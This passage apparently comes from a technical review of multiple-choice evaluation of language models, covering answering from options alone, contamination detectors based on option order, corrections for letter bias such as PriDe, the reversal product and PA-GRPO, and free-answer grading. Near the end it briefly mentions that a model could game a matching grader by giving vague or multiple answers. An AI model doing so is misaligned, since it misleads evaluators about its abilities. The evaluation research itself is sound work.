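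### Filtering out questions that models can guess

A benchmark's developers could remove every question a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov tried this with the Ukrainian exam, which has 11,990 usable questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each question eight times without the stem, with the options in random orders. It got 1,419 questions right all eight times, where blind guessing would have produced less than one. Ovcharov removed every question the model got right at least five times, which left the 8,128 mentioned above. The table shows how models did on them without the stem.

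| Model | Accuracy | Expected from letter habit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

The filter kept the questions on which Haiku preferred a wrong option, so Haiku scored below chance. Stronger models could still answer about half of these questions from the options alone, so filtering against one model doesn't prevent a better one from doing this.

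Much of this success may come from knowing the law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Ukraine's Civil Code says "minor", so a model that knows the code can reject the second option without seeing the question. Doing so takes legal knowledge, but the exam was supposed to test whether a candidate could apply that knowledge to the question.

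Whether models can answer from the options alone also depends on the format of the options. Without the question, models scored at chance on LEXAM, the Swiss law benchmark whose options are combinations such as "i and iii". Such options mean nothing without the numbered statements in the stem.

### Training on the test as a cause

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Question Really Matter?* that models can answer correctly from the options alone mainly because of contamination, meaning the models saw the test questions during training. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks and compared three possible causes.

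As a check for selection bias, shuffling the options in the choices-only test only changed average accuracy on ARC's Challenge set from 38.4% to 38.2%. The models' success therefore didn't come from favouring a particular letter or from having memorised which letter was correct.

To check whether models simply pick answers that are popular in general, Cao and colleagues replaced the distractors with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU when shown only the options fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. From this, they infer that popularity explains only part of the success and that the models had probably memorised particular sets of options. But the fall fits other explanations just as well, because new distractors also remove other cues. If the options no longer belong together, a model can't use them to work out the question, and the odd one out may be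 a different option.

In a more direct experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on the questions from 15 MMLU subjects and then gave it the choices-only test. Its accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. Training on a test can therefore produce high choices-only accuracy, although released models may have got theirs another way. The gain of about 9 points on the other subjects can't come from remembering their questions, so the model probably also learned what correct MMLU answers tend to look like.

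Ovcharov found no sign that memorization explained the results on the Ukrainian exam. He hid one distractor from each of 406 questions and asked models to fill it in, because knowing the law isn't enough to reproduce wording that an examiner invented. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the distractor almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the exam. But without the stem, they answered those questions no better than the others. There were few such questions, so the comparison could have missed a difference of 10 points. Contamination is a proven way for models to succeed on this test, but nobody has shown that it is the main one.

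### Remembering the order of the options

A model that saw a benchmark in training may also remember the order in which the options were printed. Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, use this to detect contamination. They write out a question with its four options in all 24 orders and compute the probability that the model gives each complete text. If $q$ is the question and $o_1$ to $o_4$ are its options in the published order, they flag the question when

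$$\log P(q, o_1, o_2, o_3, o_4) = \max_{\sigma} \log P(q, o_{\sigma(1)}, o_{\sigma(2)}, o_{\sigma(3)}, o_{\sigma(4)}),$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all 24 orders. The model doesn't have to answer anything. If it has no reason to prefer any order, the published one will come first for 1 question in 24, or about 4%.

To validate the method, Ni and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 500 MMLU questions and Qwen2-7B on 500 questions from CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart. They then tested each model on those questions and 500 others. The false alarm figures in the table are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

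| Times the model saw each question | MMLU, detected | MMLU, false alarms | CMMLU, detected | CMMLU, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 20% | 26% | 6% |
| 3 | 93% | 18% | 82% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 15% | 100% | 5% |

The false alarm rate on CMMLU is close to the 4% expected by chance, but on MMLU it is about four times as high. One likely reason is that some MMLU questions list their options in a natural order. A model can assign a higher probability to "2, 4, 6, 8" than to "6, 2, 8, 4" even if the question was not in its training data. Llama-2-7B may also have been trained on some of the supposedly new MMLU questions before the experiment.

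With so many false alarms, a flag on a single question is weak evidence that the model saw it. Suppose a model saw 10% of a benchmark's questions once, and the method flags 62% of those and 20% of the rest. It will flag about 24% of the benchmark, but the model will have seen only about a quarter of the flagged questions.

Comparing models on the same benchmark gives better evidence, because a natural order of options should raise the rate of flagged questions for all of them. Ni and colleagues tested 35 open models and found the highest rates among Alibaba's Qwen models. On CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark with five options per question, the method flagged 42% of the questions for Qwen2-72B, while chance would give less than 1%. The Qwen models' rates were almost ten times those of other models, a gap that is hard to explain without contamination.

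The ranking of the 35 models is less reliable because it uses a second version of the method. Since someone may have shuffled the options before training, this version flags a question if any order of its options is unusually probable. After the model had seen the MMLU questions once, this version flagged 29% of them and 27% of the questions it had not seen, so it barely distinguished the two groups. After the model had seen the MMLU questions ten times, the false-alarm rate was still about 26%.

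Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, tested the original method independently. They trained four small models ten times on 300 questions from MMLU or HellaSwag, then used the method to pick out those questions from a set that included 300 others. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 78% and 96%, while flagging every question would score 67%. A faster version, which compares only ordered pairs of options, did about as well or better in most cases. It needs 12 calculations for a question with four options. For a question with ten, it needs 90, while the full method needs more than 3.6 million.

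Cao and colleagues got a much worse result. After they trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 HellaSwag questions, the original method detected only 4% of them, the same as chance. They don't explain why, but the method can only work if the training data listed the options in the published order. Their own detector flags a question if the model, given only the options, picks the correct answer in at least two of four random orders. It reached an F1 score of 80%, but all the clean questions came from MMLU. HellaSwag's options give away more answers than MMLU's even without training on the questions, so the detector may partly have been distinguishing the two benchmarks.

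Even a correct flag doesn't show that the model learned the answer. Hidayat and colleagues used another detector, which checks whether a model can write out the original options, and Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 51% of the MMLU questions that this detector flagged. Detectors can also miss contamination if developers trained the model on paraphrased questions. Evaluators can't apply the order test to most commercial models, because it requires the probability of the whole prompt.

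## Correcting for option bias

An evaluator can correct for option bias by adjusting a model's probabilities, by combining its answers to several orders of the same options, or by changing the model. These methods remove different parts of the bias. A correction can remove most of a model's preference for one letter, but many of its answers can still change when the evaluator reorders the options.

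### Dividing out the letter preference

PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, treats the probability of a letter as a product of the model's preference for that letter and its belief in the option printed there. To estimate the preference, or prior, the evaluator shows a question in all $n$ rotations and takes the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(i) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\log P_r(i)\right).$$

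Here $P_r(i)$ is the probability of letter $i$ in rotation $r$. Each option appears under each letter once, so the model's probabilities for the option contents contribute equally to each letter's sum. Any difference between the letters must come from the prior.

Suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities for the planet question.

| Order | Jupiter's letter | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
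| Original | B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rotated once | C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Rotated twice | D | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Rotated three times | A | 0.80 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1 | | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The model favours A by a factor of two. PriDe repeats this estimate on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and averages the results. For every other question, it uses only the original order and divides each letter's probability by the prior:

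$$P_{\text{corrected}}(i) \propto \frac{P_{\text{observed}}(i)}{P_{\text{prior}}(i)}.$$

If the model gives A to D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 on another question, the division yields 1.25, 1.50, 0.75 and 0.25. Rescaled, these are 0.33, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.07, so the answer changes from A to B. (For questions in the sample, PriDe instead averages each option's probability over the rotations.)

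If A was correct, this correction has introduced an error. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, more answers changed from wrong to right than the reverse. The model usually had low confidence in the answers that changed, and the new answer was typically one of its original top two.

PriDe doesn't need an answer key, and it doesn't have to separate label bias from position bias, because the prior contains both. It assumes that one average prior fits every question. Estimates of the prior were stable for samples of 2% to 20% of the questions, and a prior estimated on one subject also reduced bias in others. Accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different, for example when a prior from MMLU's humanities questions was applied to ARC.

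### Voting over several orders

In a majority vote, the evaluator shows each question with its options in several orders and takes the option the model picks most often. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; not the PriDe team) measures how this affects accuracy by running three models on all 24 orders of each question. TinyMMLU is a small subset of MMLU.

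| Model | GPQA, average | GPQA, vote | ARC, average | ARC, vote | TinyMMLU, average | TinyMMLU, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 27.2% | 73.0% | 78.9% | 54.2% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.5% | 30.4% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 67.4% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.4% | 46.7% | 94.5% | 95.7% | 76.5% | 81.0% |

Voting helps when the correct option is the most frequent choice. If a model picks the correct option in 8 of the 24 orders and the same wrong option in 10, its average accuracy on that question is 33%, but voting lowers it to 0%. This could explain why voting did not improve the two smaller models' accuracy on GPQA, where they were close to guessing.

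A vote over a fixed set of option orders gives the same result whichever order the evaluator starts with. Its flip rate is therefore zero by construction and does not measure how steady the model is.

### Multiplying an order with its reversal

Wei and colleagues use only two orders, the original and its reversal. They multiply each option's probabilities from the two orders and choose the option with the largest product. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so on a logarithmic scale an option that moves from A to D receives the model's preference for A plus its preference for D, while one that moves from B to C receives the preferences for B and C.

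| Preference added to the log score | A | B | C | D | Total for options at A and D | Total for options at B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from A to D | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Outer letters | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| A only | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |

If a model's preference falls steadily from A to D, multiplying the probabilities from the original and reversed orders cancels it. Mars gains 3 at A and loses 3 at D, while Jupiter gains 1 at B and loses 1 at C. If the model prefers the outer letters, multiplying doesn't help, because Mars and Saturn have the advantage in both orders. A preference for A alone becomes a preference for the outer letters, because Mars is at A in one order and Saturn is at A in the other.

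Ok and colleagues checked this by adding artificial preferences to models' scores on MMLU. The reversal product gave exactly the same answers when the added preference drifted from the first letter to the last or alternated between letters. It removed almost none of a preference for the outer letters. PriDe removed most of each preference. Models' own preferences mix these patterns, so the reversal product removes only part of them.

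Multiplying the probabilities from all four rotations would cancel any fixed letter preference, because each option would appear once under each letter. But it would take twice as many calls as the reversal product.

### PriDe and the reversal product compared

Ok and colleagues compared the corrections on open models, using a first-token readout and benchmarks with at least three options per question. The placement range is again the gap that the answer-moving test measures. The ranking-change figure is the share of model pairs whose order on a benchmark depends on the rotation.

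| Correction | Placement range, points | Ranking changes, share of pairs | Change in accuracy, points | Change in consistently wrong answers, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | 0 | 0 |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the reversal product look about equally good on placement range alone (the 95% interval for their difference runs from 2.5 points in favour of the product to zero). Using both is clearly better than using either alone, which makes sense because PriDe can remove the preference for outer letters that the product leaves.

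Only the reversal product makes model rankings more stable. PriDe stopped 3.5% of the questions from flipping but made another 2.7% start flipping, so the flip rate hardly changed. The reversal product stopped 15.9% and made only 0.9% start. PriDe mainly reduces positional skew, the concentration of changing answers on certain letters. This skew matters a great deal when every correct answer is at A, but much less in an ordinary rotation, which spreads the correct answers over the letters. This is probably why PriDe can almost halve the placement range without changing how often two models swap places.

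The reversal product raised accuracy overall, but about 39% of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other. In about two in five, the model had previously been wrong in every rotation, switching between wrong options.

Ok and colleagues also tested a variant of batch calibration that divides by the arithmetic mean of each letter's probabilities instead of the geometric mean. On its own, it reduced the placement range to 8.2 points but left the ranking changes at 15.4%. Combined with the reversal product, it reduced the range to 4.6 points. PriDe's results therefore seem to come from dividing out a letter preference, whichever average is used to estimate it.

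### Pruning and an extra option

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, tried to remove the bias from the model itself. They gave a model the same question with its options in different orders and compared its internal states when it answered wrongly with those when it answered correctly. They estimated the bias as the average difference over 32 questions. They then found the rows of the model's final weight matrix that interact most strongly with this estimate and set them to zero. For Llama-3-8B, they set 32 rows to zero, about 0.05% of the weights.

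They also added "I don't know" to the options. The model can't give this answer, because the evaluator ignores its probability and takes the most probable of the original options.

| Llama-3-8B | ARC | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52.3% | 41.8% |
| Pruning | 56.7% | 43.1% |
| "I don't know" option | 60.7% | 47.3% |
| Both | 65.3% | 48.3% |
| No correction, answer written out | 65.7% | 51.9% |

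MMLU-Redux is a re-checked selection of MMLU questions. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which Choi and colleagues let the model write its answer and matched the text to the most similar option. This did at least as well as both corrections to the first-token readout, so much of Llama-3's apparent bias may have come from that readout. Mistral-7B, however, did worse when it wrote its answer, scoring 55.2% on ARC compared with 67.4% with the first-token readout.

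Pruning hardly affected Mistral-7B, but adding an "I don't know" option raised its ARC score by 2.4 points. The option also raised Claude 3 Haiku's ARC score from 65.3% to 71.4%, but did not help it on MMLU-Redux. Choi and colleagues added the option because models show more bias when they answer wrongly, and they hoped that letting models express doubt would help. This explanation is doubtful because adding "I know the answer" also improved Llama-3 on MMLU-Redux, and four copies of "I don't know" raised its ARC score to 72.4%.

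Pruning can worsen a model's performance on other tasks. Removing 32 rows lowered Llama-3's score for overlap with reference summaries from 13.8 to 11.5, though removing 8 rows had no such effect. Choi and colleagues consider the loss minor because the method is meant for multiple-choice questions. However, an evaluator who prunes a model is testing a different model from the one people use.

### Training for symbol binding and consistency

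*Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* introduces PIF, a training method that aims to strengthen symbol binding by giving the model feedback on both correct answers and constructed wrong ones. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested PIF and found that the results depended on the model. On TinyMMLU, it raised average accuracy from 67.4% to 75.1% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 54.2% to 56.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

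Their own method, PA-GRPO, rewards consistency directly. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours the answers scoring above the average of their group. PA-GRPO puts the answers to five orders of the same question (the four rotations and the reversal) into one group. An answer earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. It earns another +1 if it picks the group's most common option and −1 if it doesn't. (There are also small rewards for length and format.)

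A correct answer gets a reward of 2 if it agrees with the majority and 0 if it doesn't. A wrong answer gets 0 if it agrees and −2 if it doesn't. When most of the group picks the same wrong option, that option and the correct one both get 0, so the rewards don't favor the correct one.

In practice, accuracy didn't fall. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Consistency is the average share of the 24 orders in which the model gave its most common answer.

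| Version | ARC, accuracy | ARC, consistency | TinyMMLU, accuracy | TinyMMLU, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answers | 73.0% | 82.5% | 54.2% | 68.9% |
| Untrained, chain-of-thought | 84.6% | 84.2% | 62.4% | 74.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 89.0% | 92.1% | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| PA-GRPO, direct answers | 86.5% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 77.9% |
| PA-GRPO, chain-of-thought | 89.3% | 92.9% | 67.9% | 81.9% |

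The paper's headline result overstates the improvement because it compares the untrained model's direct answers with the trained model's chain-of-thought answers. When both models use chain-of-thought, accuracy on ARC rises by about 5 points instead of 16. Ordinary GRPO, which treats each ordering of the options as a separate question, achieves most of the gain. The parts specific to PA-GRPO add less than 1 point of consistency on ARC and 4 points on TinyMMLU.

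The training may also depend on the usual pairing of letters and positions. When the researchers moved the labels but left the options in place, the trained model's accuracy on ARC was 80.7%, compared with 89.3% in the standard test. They don't report this test for the untrained model, so part of the gap may have existed before training.

### Putting correct answers in unpopular positions

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, change the test to suit each model. They first send the model 1,000 null prompts, which ask it to choose among random letters without giving it a question. This shows how often it picks each position when it has nothing to go on. They then put correct answers more often in the positions it rarely picks. If the model picks position $i$ with probability $p_i$, the correct answer goes there with probability

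$$q_i = \frac{1/p_i}{\sum_j 1/p_j}.$$

A model that picks the four positions in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of null prompts would find the correct answer there in 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the questions. If it guessed with the same habits, it would be right 19.2% of the time. In general, the expected success rate is

$$\sum_i p_i q_i = \frac{n}{\sum_j 1/p_j} \le \frac{1}{n}.$$

SCOPE also replaces the labels with identical dashes and tends to place the distractor most similar to the correct answer far away from it.

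Jeong and colleagues argue that this prevents models from scoring points through position bias, so any accuracy above $1/n$ must come from understanding. However, random placement already limits a blind guesser to $1/n$ on average, whichever positions it favors, because $\sum_i p_i/n = 1/n$. SCOPE pushes a biased guesser below chance. Suppose two models can each answer 60% of the questions without guessing. On the rest, one guesses evenly and the other has the position bias described above. Both score 70% with random placement, but the biased model scores 67.7% with SCOPE.

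The adjustment can be extreme. Jeong and colleagues calculate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would guess correctly only 0.4% of the time on MMLU. For the formula to give such a low figure, nearly all the correct answers must have been in positions that the model picked only a handful of times in 1,000 null prompts. This guessing rate is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that a model unsure of a real question chooses as it does among random letters.

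Putting correct answers in a model's least favoured positions can also make it lose points it would have earned through partial knowledge, since a bias can tip a close decision between two plausible options. In a preliminary test on MMLU, Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.0% with the options in their original order and 53.3% with the correct answers in its least favoured positions. If its original score consisted of known answers and blind guesses, it knew 56% of the answers. Lucky guesses would then have contributed about 11 points, which is most of the 13.7 points that the test removed in trying to correct for them.

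For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on CommonsenseQA, the full method made little difference to the number of correct answers. Asked each of 500 questions five times, the model was right at least three times on 419 questions in the ordinary test and on 417 with SCOPE. It became more consistent, with the number of questions it always got right rising from 337 to 398 and the number it always got wrong from 34 to 59. (These counts come from the paper's table, and its text gives different ones.)

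SCOPE is therefore better suited to stress-testing a model than to measuring its ability. Scores are also hard to compare because each model gets a different test with a different chance level. Putting each correct answer in every position equally often, and then correcting for chance, treats all models alike.

### Grading free answers instead

An evaluator can avoid option bias by removing the options. In answer matching, the model gets only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer, which doesn't require solving the question.

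*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* tested this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose written answers a program can check. It measured agreement with that program by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Matching with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, reached 0.97, while a multiple-choice version of the same problems reached 0.26. DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 when it had the reference answer and 0.72 when it judged answers without it.

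For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, where no program can check the answers, people graded 800 responses per benchmark from four leading models. Recent matching models agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Multiple-choice results agreed with the graders much less. Dropping the options also changed the ranking of models and left more room for improvement. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by over 20%, and the best model tested scored 60%.

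These results strongly support using free answers to measure what a model can produce by itself. But the comparison is partly circular. It judges a multiple-choice test by whether the model can also write the correct answer, so agreement falls whenever a model recognises an answer that it couldn't produce. On MATH, the model chose the right option but wrote a wrong answer in 85% of the disagreements. Some of these were lucky guesses or shortcuts, but recognising a correct answer can also take real knowledge.

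Many questions, such as "Which of these planets has the greatest mass?", also can't be answered without their options. The researchers kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single correct answer, which removed more than half of them and shifted the rest towards science and mathematics. Rewriting the removed questions or listing several reference answers would save more of them. Medical questions that ask for the best answer would still be difficult to pose without options, because the options determine which treatments the model should compare.

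Free answers also create new ways to cheat. A model could give a vague answer, or several at once, and get credit if the matching model accepts one. The paper didn't test this and therefore suggests reporting multiple-choice scores as well. Some practical tasks, such as assigning a customer's message to a department, are themselves choices. For those, a test with options is closer to the real task, and the evaluator needs to test the effect of their order too.

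### The cost in model calls

The table gives the extra calls for a four-option question, compared with asking it once. PriDe needs three extra calls for 5% of the questions and none for the rest, an average of 0.15 per question.

| Method | Extra calls per question | One-off work |
|---|---|---|
| PriDe, 5% sample | 0.15 | None |
| Reversal product | 1 | None |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 1.15 | None |
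| Vote over four rotations | 3 | None |
| Vote over all orders | 23 | None |
| "I don't know" option | 0 | None |
| Pruning | 0 | At least 768 calls (32 questions in 24 orders) |
| PIF or PA-GRPO | 0 | Training the model |
| SCOPE | 0 | 1,000 null prompts per model |
| Answer matching | 1, to the matching model | Removing unsuitable questions |

With ten options, PriDe needs 0.45 extra calls per question, the reversal product still needs 1, and a vote over the rotations needs 9. A vote over all orders is no longer practical.

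PriDe and the reversal product also need the model's probabilities. GPT-3.5-turbo didn't provide them, so Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each prompt instead, which raises PriDe's total to about 115 calls per question. Voting, the extra option, SCOPE and answer matching need only the model's written answers.

The number of model calls can be a misleading guide to the cost of answer matching. Models tend to write longer responses when they see options, because they often solve the problem first and then go through the options if their result isn't listed. For the 17 models in the answer-matching study, answer matching with DeepSeek V3 as the grader cost no more in total than the multiple-choice test, and using the smaller Llama-4-Scout could cost less.
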